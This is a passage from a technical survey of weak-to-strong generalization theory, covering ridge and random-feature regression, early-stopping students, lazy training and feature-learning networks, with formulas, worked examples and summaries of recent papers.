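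However, that teacher also needed a penalty. The true weights in the power-law model have the same average size in every direction, so ridge regression with the right penalty is again the best linear method. With the same 200 true labels, it would give the teacher an error of about 0.12, and no linear method could train a better student on that teacher's predictions. The lost information helps the interpolating student, but only about a quarter as much as a good penalty would have helped the teacher.

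### Misfit averaged over training runs

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the connection between a student's gain and its misfit. The earlier theorem of Charikar and colleagues assumed that the set of possible students was convex and included the truth. Xu and colleagues drop both assumptions by averaging over training runs.

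For a given student, consider all the teachers that could have led to it, and average their predictions according to how likely each teacher is. Xu and colleagues call this average the posterior mean teacher. If the student matches it, the teachers' deviations from the student cancel on average. For squared error, this gives

expected student error = expected teacher error − expected misfit

If the student does not match the average, its error can be higher, and the theorem bounds the increase using the distance between the student and the average. The bound also holds for other Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted probabilities.

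The unpenalized student with 400 weak labels shows why the match matters. Its misfit is 0.33, yet its error is 0.07 higher than its teacher's. In the directions the student lost, its weights are zero, while the teacher's weights equal the true weights when averaged over possible teachers. A student can therefore disagree strongly with its teacher because it lost some of the true signal, as well as because it lost the teacher's mistakes.

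Xu and colleagues also give an overparameterized ridge example in which a large enough student approaches the posterior mean teacher while keeping a positive misfit, so it outperforms its own teacher. The posterior mean teacher is usually impossible to compute in practice, but they suggest that averaging several teachers may approximate it.

For classification, their theory favors students that make confident predictions. It also suggests reversing the roles of the teacher's and student's probabilities in the usual cross-entropy loss, which makes training less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty. In their experiments, combining the usual and reversed losses consistently improved the students.

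## Random-feature students trained with a penalty

A penalty on large weights can change both the size of a student's error and how quickly it falls as labels are added. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, by Wu, Chen, Misiakiewicz and Mondelli, compares the scaling exponents of a teacher and a student that both use ridge regression. An exponent of 2/3 means that using 1,000 times as many labels divides the error by 100. The student's exponent can be higher than its teacher's, even when the teacher's error does not fall at all, but this never happens if the student fits every weak label.

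### Two networks with random features

Both models are two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. Each feature is a function of the input, such as the hyperbolic tangent of a randomly weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Training chooses only the output weights, by ridge regression. Here, ridge regression minimizes the total squared training error, instead of the average, plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared output weights.

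The teacher has N_T features, a penalty λ_T and n true labels with noise variance σ². The student has N_S features, a penalty λ_S and m weak labels on fresh inputs. Each model draws its own features from the same distribution, so the student's features are no better than the teacher's.

An infinitely wide network of this kind has a fixed list of principal directions, each a function of the input. Wu, Chen and colleagues assume that the variance along the k-th direction is k^(−α), with α > 1, and that the true function's variance along it is k^(−(1+2αr)), with r > 0. A larger r concentrates more of the true function's variance in the first few directions. If r is above 1/2, an infinitely wide network can represent the true function with output weights whose squares have a finite sum.

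### How many directions a model learns

As with minimum-norm interpolation, a model keeps on average a fraction v/(v + μ) of the function it is learning along a direction with variance v, but the effective penalty μ now depends on λ and the number of features too. Let K be the sum of these fractions over all directions, which is the effective number of directions the model learns. For a model with n labels, N features and penalty λ, the two equations that determine μ in the paper combine into one:

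λ = μn(1 − K/n)(1 − K/N)

Without a penalty, one of the two factors must be zero, so K equals the number of labels or the number of features, whichever is smaller. A penalty can only lower K. Up to constant factors, K is the smallest of three quantities:

(n/λ)^(1/α), n and N

The student's K follows the same rule, with m in place of n. Wu, Chen and colleagues write both values as powers of n, the number of true labels: K_T = n^(z_t) for the teacher and K_S = n^(z_s) for the student. A student that interpolates its m weak labels has K_S = m.

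### A formula for the student's error

The test error depends on the random draw of the models' inputs and features. A deterministic equivalent replaces this random error with an explicit formula in terms of only the variances, the true function, the noise level, and the models' sizes and penalties. Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, derived one for a single model, which applies to the teacher. For the student, Wu, Chen and colleagues first hold the teacher's learned function fixed and average over the student's inputs and features, then average over the teacher's inputs and features.

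The part of the formula that comes from label noise is the easiest to interpret. Up to constants, it is

teacher: σ² × K_T/n

student, if K_S < K_T: σ² × (K_S/n) × (1 + K_T/m)

Dong and colleagues found the same two parts. The first, σ²K_S/n, is the noise the student copies from the teacher along the directions it learns. The second is the teacher's remaining noise multiplied by K_S/m. If K_S is at least K_T, the student inherits all of the teacher's noise error, again up to constants.

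The guarantee for the teacher's formula is stronger than the one for the student's. Defilippis and colleagues proved that the teacher's actual error differs from the formula by at most a small fraction of the predicted error. In typical cases this fraction shrinks like 1/√n + 1/√N_T, up to logarithmic factors, so the formula stays accurate even when the error is tiny. The student's bound is additive, meaning that the gap it allows shrinks at a similar rate but is not proportional to the student's error and can be much larger than it. Wu, Chen and colleagues conjecture that a proportional bound also holds for the student.

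Both guarantees also assume that the features behave somewhat like independent variables with light tails. Defilippis and colleagues acknowledge that many nonlinear features violate this assumption, but their formula closely matched simulations that used nonlinear features on pictures of clothing.

### When the student's error falls faster

Suppose first that a model has plenty of features. Learning more directions reduces the part of the true function that it misses, which contributes about K^(−2αr) to the error when r is at most 1. But it also raises the noise error, σ²K/n. The two are in balance when K is about n^(1/(1+2αr)), which gives the best possible exponent,

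2αr/(1 + 2αr)

For r ≤ 1, no method that learns from n noisy true labels can guarantee a better exponent for all functions of this kind. For r > 1, the formula uses 1 in place of r, because ridge regression shrinks even the strongest directions too much to benefit from an easier target.

A teacher with the right width and penalty already has this exponent. This is also the best exponent a student can reach, so none of the teacher's students can improve on it.

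With any other teacher, the student can improve the exponent only if z_t > z_s, meaning that it learns fewer directions than its teacher by a factor that grows as a power of n. Otherwise it inherits all of the teacher's noise error and misses at least as much of the signal. The other conditions for improvement depend on which error dominates in the teacher.

If noise dominates the teacher's error, the teacher has learned too many directions, and some student can always achieve a better exponent. That student must learn few enough directions to leave out most of the noise, but enough to keep its missed signal below the teacher's error. It also needs enough features to learn those directions, and more weak labels than directions. Wu, Chen and colleagues call this variance reduction. As in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student can make up for the teacher's penalty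 being too weak.

Requiring more weak labels than directions rules out interpolation. When K_S = m, the second part of the student's noise error becomes σ²K_T/n, which is the teacher's entire noise error. According to a remark in the paper's discussion, students with very small penalties can improve the exponent if they have few enough weak labels. Such students interpolate, so the remark contradicts the paper's theorem. The theorem is consistent with the earlier negative result of Ildiz and colleagues.

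### A teacher whose error never falls

When α = 2 and r = 1/2, a teacher with unlimited features and a negligible penalty fits all n noisy labels, so K_T = n and its noise error does not shrink as n grows. Defilippis and colleagues identified this plateau, which for α = 2 occurs whenever the penalty is 1/n or smaller. Their error bound covers penalties down to about n^(−13/12). With a penalty that small, the formula gives a teacher error of almost exactly σ², the same tempered overfitting as in the earlier power-law model.

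The best exponent is 2/3, and reaching it requires learning roughly n^(1/3) directions. A student with about n^(1/3) features can do this from n weak labels, even without a penalty, because its small width limits what it can learn.

For n = 1,000,000, the student has 100 features and a million weak labels. It is therefore not overparameterized, and it cannot fit its labels exactly. If the noise variance is 1, the formulas give these errors:

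| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 1.20 |
| Teacher | 1.00 |
| Student with 100 features | 0.0015 |
| Same 100-feature model trained on the true labels | 0.0013 |
| Unlimited features, best penalty, true labels | 0.00013 |

The teacher is barely more accurate than predicting zero, but a student trained on its labels is almost as accurate as the same model trained on the true labels. Nearly all of the teacher's error lies outside the directions that 100 features can capture. The student's noise error is about 0.0003, of which 0.0002 comes from noise along the directions it learns and 0.0001 from the remaining noise in the weak labels. Most of the student's error comes from signal that 100 random features cannot represent.

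If n and m both rise to a billion and the student's width rises to 1,000, the teacher's error stays at 1.00 and the student's falls to about 0.00002. This is a 70-fold reduction, while the exponent implies a 100-fold one. At r = 1/2, the error of a student limited by its width also has a logarithmic factor, which the exponents do not include.

The student also needs enough weak labels. With n still at a million but only 10,000 weak labels, the 100-feature student's error is about 0.011, because it has too few labels to average out the teacher's noise. The student can reach the best exponent only if the number of weak labels grows at least as fast as K_T, which here equals n.

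As in the earlier regression examples, a suitable penalty would have helped the teacher even more. The last row of the table shows that the same true labels were enough to reach an error of 0.00013. The student is useful when only the teacher's predictions are available.

This example relies on the formula's exponents, because the proved error bound is too loose to cover it. For a student with n^(1/3) features, the gap allowed by the bound shrinks no faster than n^(−1/6), much more slowly than the predicted error of n^(−2/3). The theorem covers some settings with α near 1 and r near 0, including some where the teacher's error stays constant while the student reaches the best exponent. However, the best exponent in those settings is close to zero.

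### How width and penalty work together

The formulas also show what happens to other students of the same teacher. All of the students below have a million weak labels.

| Student's features | Error without a penalty | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 0.27 | 0.0003 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.0003 |

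Without a penalty, the student does best with about 200 features, where its error is 0.0009. With fewer features it fits less of the signal, and with more it fits more of the noise. Near a million features, where an exact fit is only just possible, the error becomes extremely large. It then falls as more features are added, but even with unlimited features it is only 25% below the teacher's. Changing the number of weak labels would help this interpolating student very little, because its error is lowest at about half a million labels and is only 30% below the teacher's there.

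With a suitable penalty, extra features do no harm. A student with unlimited features and a penalty of about 180 has an error of 0.00027, less than a third of the best error without a penalty. This student is overparameterized because it has far more features than labels, but its penalty stops it from fitting the labels. The exponent is 2/3 whether few features or a penalty limits the directions the student learns.

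The penalized student's error is still about twice that of the best model trained on the true labels. When the teacher interpolated its noisy labels, it also put extra noise into the directions the student needs. More weak labels would narrow the gap, but even with unlimited labels the student's error would be about 1.6 times that of the best model.

Defilippis and colleagues found the minimum number of features needed for the best exponent. For α = 2 and r = 1/2, this minimum is n^(1/3), or about 100 features for a million labels. An earlier guarantee by Rudi and Rosasco required about n^(2/3), or 10,000. With fewer features than the minimum, no choice of penalty can achieve the best exponent. In the table, a penalty does not help the student with 10 features because that student already learns too little.

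### A teacher with too few features

A wider student can also correct a teacher that is too narrow. The teacher's main error is then in the signal and can occur even if the true labels have no noise. Each random feature mixes many principal directions. When a narrow teacher combines its features to match the true function, it adds unwanted components along other directions, mostly those near the limit of what it can learn. A student that learns fewer directions can leave out most of these components. Wu, Chen and colleagues call this bias reduction.

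Bias reduction has stricter conditions than variance reduction. It requires r > 1/2, so that enough of the true function lies in the first few directions. The teacher must have too few features to reach the best exponent, and its error must come mostly from that shortage. The student must have more features than the teacher but learn fewer directions.

This last condition makes a penalty essential. Without one, a student would learn as many directions as it has features or labels. The student here has more features than the teacher and must learn fewer directions than it has weak labels, so only the penalty can keep K_S below K_T. The paper's discussion suggests that bias reduction is still possible with unlimited weak labels, and treats the penalty as irrelevant in that case. But under the paper's own conditions, bias reduction with unlimited labels requires the penalty to grow with the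 number of labels.

When α = 2 and r = 1, the best exponent is 4/5. A teacher with n^0.3 features and no penalty has an exponent of only 0.6, and adding a penalty would not improve it at this width. A student with n^0.6 features, trained on n weak labels with a penalty of n^0.6, reaches 4/5.

With a million true labels and a noise variance of 1, the teacher has 63 features and an error of about 0.0008. The student, with about 4,000 features and a penalty of about 4,000, effectively learns 24 directions and inherits about 2% of the teacher's error in the signal. Its error is about 0.0001, an eighth of the teacher's.

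A student with 24 features and no penalty also learns 24 directions, but its error is about 0.005, six times the teacher's. Its 24 features separate the directions it needs from the rest even less well than the teacher's 63 do. The 4,000-feature student can represent the first few directions with almost no mixing from the others, and its penalty suppresses the later ones.

The two examples show that a student's strength depends on more than its width. In the first, the teacher had unlimited features, and a student with 100 features was far more accurate because the teacher had fitted noise. In the second, the teacher was too narrow, so the student needed more features as well as a penalty. The earlier results on linear random features also restricted the width of students trained without a penalty. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature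 Networks, Provably*, attribute the gain to the student's larger size, but their student stops training early, which limits what it learns much as a penalty does.

### Simulations and handwritten digits

Wu, Chen and colleagues simulated Gaussian data with 20,000 dimensions, using features that were random weighted sums without a nonlinearity. They measured how the errors fell as the number of true labels grew, and averaged 25 runs in each of three regimes:

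| Teacher | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dominated by noise, with an error that does not fall | A properly tuned student reached the best exponent |
| Dominated by error in the signal, with noiseless labels | Two of three students improved the exponent |
| Optimally tuned | No student improved the exponent |

In simulations, the measured errors closely followed the formulas for both teachers and students. This is useful evidence for the student's formula, because its proved bound is often too loose to establish the exponents. But the simulations use the kind of data the theory assumes, so they cannot show whether the same exponents appear with other features.

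A second set of experiments used nonlinear features, first on Gaussian inputs and then on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The teacher and student had the same number of features and labels, and the teacher's penalty was half the student's. Wu, Chen and colleagues estimated the variances and the true function from a large dataset, put them into the formula and compared its predictions with the average of 10 runs. The predictions matched the measured errors well across different numbers of features, numbers of labels and penalties.

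The formula can therefore describe such a student on real images, even ones that may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The MNIST experiment did not test whether the student's error falls faster than its teacher's as the number of true labels grows. Testing this would require scaling the widths and penalties with the number of true labels, as in the Gaussian simulations.

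## Random-feature students that stop early

A student can avoid its teacher's errors by stopping training before it learns them. Medvedev and colleagues proved this for random-feature models in which the student's only advantage is its width. Their teacher has N_T features and unlimited noiseless true labels. It finds the best output weights its features allow, so all its error comes from having too few features. The student has far more features, or infinitely many, and unlimited weak labels. Its output weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, until training stops at a chosen time.

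### What the student learns first

Gradient flow learns each principal direction of the student's features separately. After time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−vt) of the teacher's component along a direction with variance v. That fraction is 63% at time 1/v and more than 99% at time 5/v, so the student learns high-variance directions faster. Stopping early therefore helps if the target lies in directions that the student learns quickly and the teacher's errors lie in directions that it learns slowly.

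This happens with ReLU features. Each feature computes a randomly weighted sum of the input's coordinates, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Medvedev and colleagues draw the inputs and the random weights uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions. The principal directions are then spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. Each group is perpendicular to all polynomials of lower degree. For example, the product of two different coordinates is a spherical harmonic of degree two.

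There are about d^k/k! independent functions of degree k. Their combined share of the features' variance barely depends on d, so each function's share falls like d^(−k). In 100 dimensions, a degree-four function has about 1/10,000 of the variance of a degree-two function and takes about 10,000 times as long to learn. ReLU features contain no functions of odd degree above one.

A teacher with more features than there are functions of the target's degree can represent the target almost completely. Most of its error comes from unwanted components that its random features introduce, as with the narrow teacher in the previous section. For this wider teacher, those components are mostly functions of higher degree than the target, and the student learns them much later than the target.

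### Upper bounds

Let L be the teacher's error on a target with variance 1. Medvedev and colleagues proved that a ReLU student stopped at the right time has an error of at most order L^1.49, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the target has degree k and the teacher has at least on the order of d^(2k) features. When the teacher's error falls by a factor of 100, this bound falls by a factor of about 950. For linear networks, they obtained an exponent of 2 with a suitable covariance spectrum.

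The ReLU proof adds up three sources of student error: the part of the target that the student has not yet learned, the teacher's higher-degree error that it has started to copy, and any teacher error in low-degree functions, which it learns as fast as the target. The proof overestimates the last source, so the exponent of 1.49 is lower than necessary.

### The squared-error limit

Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student's error is at least ¾L². Their proof is geometric. Treat functions as vectors whose squared length is their average square over all inputs. The teacher is the closest function to the truth that its features can express, so the line from the teacher to the truth is perpendicular to the teacher, whose squared length is 1 − L. The student learns between 0% and 100% of each of the teacher's components, which places it inside the ball whose diameter runs from zero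 to the teacher. The squared distance from the truth to the nearest point of that ball is

[√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]² / 4

This is never below ¾L², and it approaches L² when L is small.

The argument holds for any student width, features and stopping time, and for a ridge penalty. The limit applies even to a student whose pretrained features single out the truth. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's is at least 0.65. A limit of the same order applies to a chain of students, each teaching the next. None of them can have a larger norm than the first teacher, so the last one's error is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², which is more than L²/4.

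At the limit, the student's remaining error is mostly shrinkage. The best teacher for a given set of features outputs (1 − L) times the truth, plus an error perpendicular to the truth. A student that removed all of the perpendicular error would output (1 − L) times the truth, leaving an error of L². The earlier example from Xue and colleagues fits this exactly, with a teacher error of 0.40 and a student error of 0.16. Dividing such a student's outputs by 1 − L would make them perfect, and a classifier would not need this correction.

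The limit therefore does not conflict with Wu and Sahai's classifiers, which approach perfect accuracy with almost random teachers. It also does not apply to the teacher in the previous section, whose error stayed at 1.00 while its student's error was 0.0015. That teacher had fitted noisy labels, so it was far from the best predictor its features allowed, and its output contained the true function at nearly full size.

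### Bias and variance

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived deterministic equivalents for both models' errors when the student is infinitely wide. If the target lies in a single degree whose functions each have variance v, the formulas become

teacher's error: L = ν/(v + ν)

student's error: [L + (1 − L)e^(−vt)]² + L(1 − L) × R(t)

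Here ν is the number that makes the fractions vᵢ/(vᵢ + ν), summed over all directions, equal the teacher's width N_T.

The first term of the student's error is its squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the students of many teachers with different random features. It falls during training until only the shrinkage, L², remains. The second term is the variance, which measures how far a single student departs from that average because of its teacher's features. R(t) is the share of the teacher's variance that the student has copied, and it rises from 0 to 1.

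With unlimited training time, the bias and variance terms add up to L, the teacher's error. If L is 1%, the bias is only 0.01% and the variance is 0.99%, so stopping early enough can remove nearly all of the error.

The formulas are derived for Gaussian features, but the components of ReLU features are not Gaussian. Oliveira and Paquette assume universality, meaning that this difference stops mattering in high dimensions, so that the ratio of the actual error to the formula tends to 1 as d grows. This is a strong requirement when the student's error is tiny, and they leave its proof open. In simulations with real ReLU teachers in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions, the errors followed the formulas closely.

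### A degree-two target and a teacher of width d³

For a degree-two target and a teacher with d³ features, the formulas give a teacher error of order 1/d and a student error of order 1/d². In 100 dimensions, such a teacher has a million features and an error of 0.00064. A million features is plenty for the 5,049 functions of degree two, but too few for the 4.4 million of degree four.

The table shows the student's error at different stopping times. The unit of time is 1/v, where v is the variance of a degree-two function.

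| Stopping time | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.000054 |
| 10 | 0.0000005 |
| 20 | 0.0000004 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003 |
| 10,000 | 0.00013 |
| 100,000 | 0.00034 |
| No stopping | 0.00064 |

The student's error falls below its teacher's at a time of about 3.7 and stays below it at every later finite time. At its minimum, the student's error is about 1,500 times lower than the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette use a stopping time of (log N_T + log(1/L))/v, which is about 21 in these units, but the stopping time does not have to be that precise, because the error stays within twice its minimum from a time of about 8 to about 375.

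By time 100,000, the student has copied the teacher's degree-four errors, which make up 53% of the total. It needs tens of millions of time units to copy the degree-six errors, and even longer to copy the rest.

In higher dimensions, the teacher's error is about 0.07/d and the best student's is about 0.005/d², where d is the number of dimensions. Multiplying d by 10 therefore divides the teacher's error by 10 and the best student's by 100.

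### Fitting to the end

When the weak labels cover every possible input, a student trained indefinitely becomes the same function as its teacher and so has exactly the same error. Making the student wider doesn't change this, because benign overfitting requires a difference between training inputs and new ones.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) points out that Medvedev and colleagues' result needs early stopping because the student trains on the whole population. Early stopping is not strictly required with finite samples, as the earlier results on regression students show.

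In the 100-dimensional example, the earlier formulas for minimum-norm regression give an infinitely wide student that fits a million weak labels exactly an error of about 0.00005, roughly a twelfth of its teacher's. The functions of degree four and above outnumber the labels and absorb most of the teacher's errors, as the junk features did in the first worked example. With 100 million labels, the student can learn the degree-four functions, and its error rises to about 0.00034. The student that stops early has a far lower error than either, even with unlimited labels.

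### Five phases

Oliveira and Paquette also analyzed other teacher widths and stopping times. Let the target have degree k and the teacher have d^w features. Suppose the student stops when it has learned the functions up to degree s but none higher, which takes time of order d^(s+1) log d in their scaling. If w is greater than k, the teacher's error L is of order d^(−(w−k)).

| Teacher's width | Stopping degree | Student's error |
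|---|---|---|
| w ≤ k | Any | Does not vanish, and neither does the teacher's |
| w > k | s < k | Does not vanish |
| w > k | k ≤ s ≤ (w + k)/2 | Order L² |
| w > k | (w + k)/2 < s < w | Order L^ρ, with ρ between 1 and 2 |
| w > k | s ≥ w | Order L |

In the first phase, the teacher has too few features to represent the target, so its labels contain little of what the student needs. In the second, the student stops before it has learned the target. The third phase reaches the squared-error limit, apart from a possible logarithmic factor at its upper edge. In the fourth, the student has copied enough of the teacher's variance for it to dominate, and the exponent is

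ρ = (3w − k − 2s)/(w − k)

In the last phase, the student has learned the degrees that contain most of the teacher's error and can improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor.

A teacher with d³ features and a degree-two target has no fourth phase, because the next degree that ReLU features contain is four, which is beyond the teacher's capacity. If the teacher has d⁵ features and the student stops at degree four, the teacher's error is of order d^(−3) and the student's is of order d^(−5), which gives ρ = 5/3. The student's error would be of order d^(−6) if it stopped at degree two.

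The nonlinearity matters mainly because it determines which degrees the features contain. Hyperbolic tangent features contain only odd degrees, and Oliveira and Paquette derive the same quadratic gain with them for odd-degree targets.

These formulas predict larger gains than the earlier upper bound guarantees. For a student that stops at the target's degree, the bound of Medvedev and colleagues implies an improvement only if w is greater than 2k, while the formulas predict one whenever w is greater than k. For example, the bound guarantees no improvement for a degree-two target and a teacher of width d³. The bound's exponent never exceeds 5/3 in this setting and tends to 3/2 for very wide teachers, which explains the figure of 1.49.

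But the bound needs no universality assumption. It also applies when the number of dimensions stays fixed while the teacher's width grows, a case that the phases do not cover.

### Targets with two degrees

When a target has several degrees, each has its own best stopping time, so a single stopping time may not be best for all of them. Oliveira and Paquette show that the student still improves by a power of d if the teacher can represent every degree in the target. If k is now the highest degree in the target and the student stops at a degree s with k ≤ s < w, its error is at most of order d^(−(w−k)) × L, regardless of how the target's variance is divided among the degrees.

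In two examples of what can go wrong, the target is mostly a degree-two function, with a small share of its variance in a degree-four function.

In the first example, the teacher has d³ features and the degree-four share is c/d, for a constant c. The teacher learns the degree-two part but almost none of the degree-four part, so its error is about (0.07 + c)/d in high dimensions. A student that stops in time removes nearly all of the 0.07/d, but it cannot remove the c/d because the weak labels contain almost none of the degree-four part. If c is 0.07, even the best student only halves the teacher's error, whatever the dimension. The teacher's error tends to zero as d grows, so an accurate teacher does not guarantee a large gain.

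In the second example, the teacher has d⁵ features, enough for both parts, and the degree-four share is of order d^(−5). Either part alone would allow a quadratic gain. The teacher's error is of order d^(−3), so a quadratic gain would reduce the student's error to order d^(−6).

If the student stops before learning degree four, it misses the small part of the target, which leaves an error of order d^(−5). If it continues, it also copies the degree-four errors that the teacher made while fitting the large part, which are also of order d^(−5). No stopping time avoids both errors, so the best student's error is of order d^(−5), or L^(5/3).

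When the student stops below the target's highest degree, the outcome depends on how much of the target's variance lies above the stopping degree. If s is below w, the student improves on its teacher by more than a constant factor only if this variance is negligible compared with the teacher's error. This is hard to check from the weak labels alone, because the teacher may have missed those parts of the target.

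### Stopping early without a larger student

Early stopping can also help a student that is no larger than its teacher. In linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) gives conditions under which a student that trains for fewer steps outperforms its teacher by leaving out noise in the low-variance directions. The student is deliberately the weaker learner in this analysis.

Geng, Hansen and Li (2026) study linear classifiers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)*. According to a summary by the research-news site PulseAugur, they find that under specific data distributions, students can outperform their teachers without greater capacity. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi describe this as a result about finite-time logistic training and note that it relies on stopping before convergence.

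A short calculation shows how stopping early can help such a classifier. Suppose the features are independent and Gaussian, the weak labels are the signs of a linear teacher's scores, and the student's weights start at zero. The first small step of logistic training then works like the averaging in Wu and Sahai's simulations, giving each feature a weight proportional to the teacher's weight times the feature's variance. This exaggerates the high-variance features. With unlimited labels and training time, the student's weights turn towards the teacher's direction and the exaggeration disappears.

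The 70%-accurate teacher from the first section mixed the true feature and one irrelevant feature in proportions of 0.73 to 1. If the true feature has ten times the variance of the irrelevant one, a student that stops after the first step mixes them in proportions of 7.3 to 1 and is right 96% of the time. Training to the end would lower its accuracy to 70%. If the variances are equal, the first step already gives the teacher's proportions, so stopping early changes nothing. If the irrelevant feature has ten times the variance of the true one, the student that stops early is right only 52% of the time and would do better by training until it matched the teacher.

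## Networks that learn their own features

In the models discussed so far, training only adjusted the weights on a fixed set of features. When a whole neural network is trained, its earlier layers also change, and so do the features they compute. The result can then depend on the initial weights of those layers, which in a fine-tuned model come from pretraining.

### Lazy training

Some networks behave as if their features were fixed even though every layer trains. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this lazy training. Let h(w) be the network's output with weights w, and let w₀ be the starting weights. Near the start, the output is close to its linearization,

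h(w₀) + Dh(w₀)(w − w₀)

where Dh(w₀) contains the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. Training is lazy if the network stays close to this linear model until training stops. If the derivatives change substantially, the network is learning features.

For squared error, training is lazy when the following number is much smaller than 1:

κ = ‖h(w₀) − y‖ × ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

Here y is the target output and D²h contains the second derivatives, which measure how fast the features change. For example, a model with two weights, u and v, that both start at 1 could have the output α(uv − 1) and a target of 1, so that κ is 1/(2α). If α = 1, uv has to reach 2, so the weights and the first derivatives each grow by 41%. If α = 100, uv only has to reach 1.01, and they grow by about 0.5%.

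Whether a network becomes lazy therefore depends on the scale of its output as well as its width. A two-layer network with m hidden units becomes lazy as m grows if its output is the sum over the units divided by √m, but does not necessarily do so if its output is the average over the units.

A lazy student is a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights at initialization. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, these include derivatives for the hidden weights, so the features are richer than a random-feature model's but still fixed. If the student's output starts at zero and it is trained on the weak labels with squared error, it approaches the minimum-norm interpolator for these features. Two earlier results then apply. If the teacher is linear in the same features, the student projects it onto the span of the new inputs.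 A student whose training stops early learns the high-variance directions first.

Other results need more than lazy training. Wu and Sahai assume independent Gaussian features, but the features in lazy training are derivatives of a single network, and these depend on each other. Wu and Sahai also need unlimited training time to link logistic training to minimum-norm interpolation, whereas Chizat and colleagues guarantee laziness only up to a fixed time for losses like the logistic loss.

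Whether lazy training helps depends on the network. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional image networks lost accuracy as they became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) also found that convolutional networks did better with feature learning, but that fully connected networks generally did better with lazy training. According to *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuning a large pretrained model is often, but not always, close to lazy training.

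### Easy and hard signals

Oh, Song and Yun prove in *From Linear to Nonlinear* that a student can overfit weak labels benignly while its first layer trains. Each of their inputs has three patches, like regions of an image. One patch is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of about d directions. The other two contain signals that reveal the label:

- **Easy signals:** one fixed vector for each class, of length ‖μ‖.
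- **Hard signals:** another vector for each class, of length ‖ν‖, which appears with a plus or a minus sign equally often.

A fraction p_e of the inputs has only easy signals, a fraction p_h has only hard ones, and a fraction p_b has one of each.

The teacher is a linear convolutional network, which applies the same weights to every patch and adds up the results. It gives opposite scores to a hard signal and the same signal with its sign reversed, so it cannot use hard signals. Trained on true labels, it correctly classifies nearly all inputs with an easy signal and about half of the rest, so its error is about p_h/2.

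The student has a set of filters for each class. Each filter applies its own weights to every patch and replaces negative results with zero. The student's output is the average response of one class's filters minus that of the other's. Training changes only the filters, whereas in a random-feature model it changes only the output weights. One filter can respond to a hard signal and another to its negative, so the student can learn both. It can also copy its teacher exactly by giving one class a filter with the teacher's weights and the other class a filter with the opposite weights.

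The student learns the hard signals from inputs that contain both easy and hard signals. The teacher labels these inputs correctly because of the easy signal, and the label shows which class the hard signal belongs to. Inputs with only hard signals contribute little at first, since half of their labels are wrong.

### With few weak labels

Let E = ‖μ‖²/σ² and H = ‖ν‖²/σ² be the strengths of the easy and hard signals, and let n be the number of weak labels. In what Oh and colleagues call the data-scarce regime, n is much smaller than

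d / [(2p_e + p_b)E]

with a further logarithmic factor in the training time. The student then fits its labels mainly by memorizing the noise patches, and its training loss falls as low as desired. What happens on new inputs depends on

Q = n p_b² H² / d

If Q is above a certain constant, the test error is at most

(p_e + p_b) exp(−c n(2p_e + p_b)²E²/d) + p_h exp(−cQ)

for another constant c, so the overfitting becomes benign as Q grows. If Q is below a smaller constant, the overfitting is harmful and the error is at least 0.12p_h.

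A rough calculation shows where Q comes from. About np_b inputs contain both signals, and their contributions add up along the hard signal, so the student's response to that signal in a new input is proportional to np_b‖ν‖². The noise patches the student memorized also contribute to its response to the new noise patch, but with random signs, so their total is about √n × σ²√d. Dividing the signal response by the noise response gives the same ratio of survival to contamination that determined accuracy in the linear models, and Q is the square of that ratio.

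A student in the "harmful" regime could still outperform its teacher. The lower bound on the student's error, 0.12p_h, is less than a quarter of the teacher's error of p_h/2, so the theorem only rules out a student error close to zero.

### With many weak labels

The data-abundant regime begins when n is much larger than d/(p_bH), again with a logarithmic factor. The signals are so plentiful that the student learns them before it memorizes the noise. Oh and colleagues prove that training can be stopped early at a point where the student predicts the true label of every training input, including those with wrong weak labels. Its error on new inputs then has the same upper bound as in the benign case.

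The paper has no theorem about what happens later in training, but in its simulations the accuracy often fell to the teacher's level or lower. The paper attributes this to the logistic loss, which gives less weight to examples the student already fits. If p_e is 0.4 and p_h and p_b are both 0.3, for example, 1,000 inputs contain 900 hard patches, 600 with correct labels and 300 with wrong ones, so the correct labels have more influence at first. Half of the correctly labelled patches are in inputs that also have an easy signal, which the student soon fits. Once those inputs count for little, 300 correctly labelled patches remain against 300 wrongly labelled ones. The wrong labels then have more influence because the student's predictions still disagree with them, and the student starts to unlearn the hard signals.

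Feature learning may make the early phase more useful. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) reports that networks concentrate on easy examples early in training, and do so much more when they learn features than when they are lazy. If a teacher's mistakes are mostly on hard examples, a feature-learning student would fit many correct labels before the wrong ones.

### Simulations and altered digits

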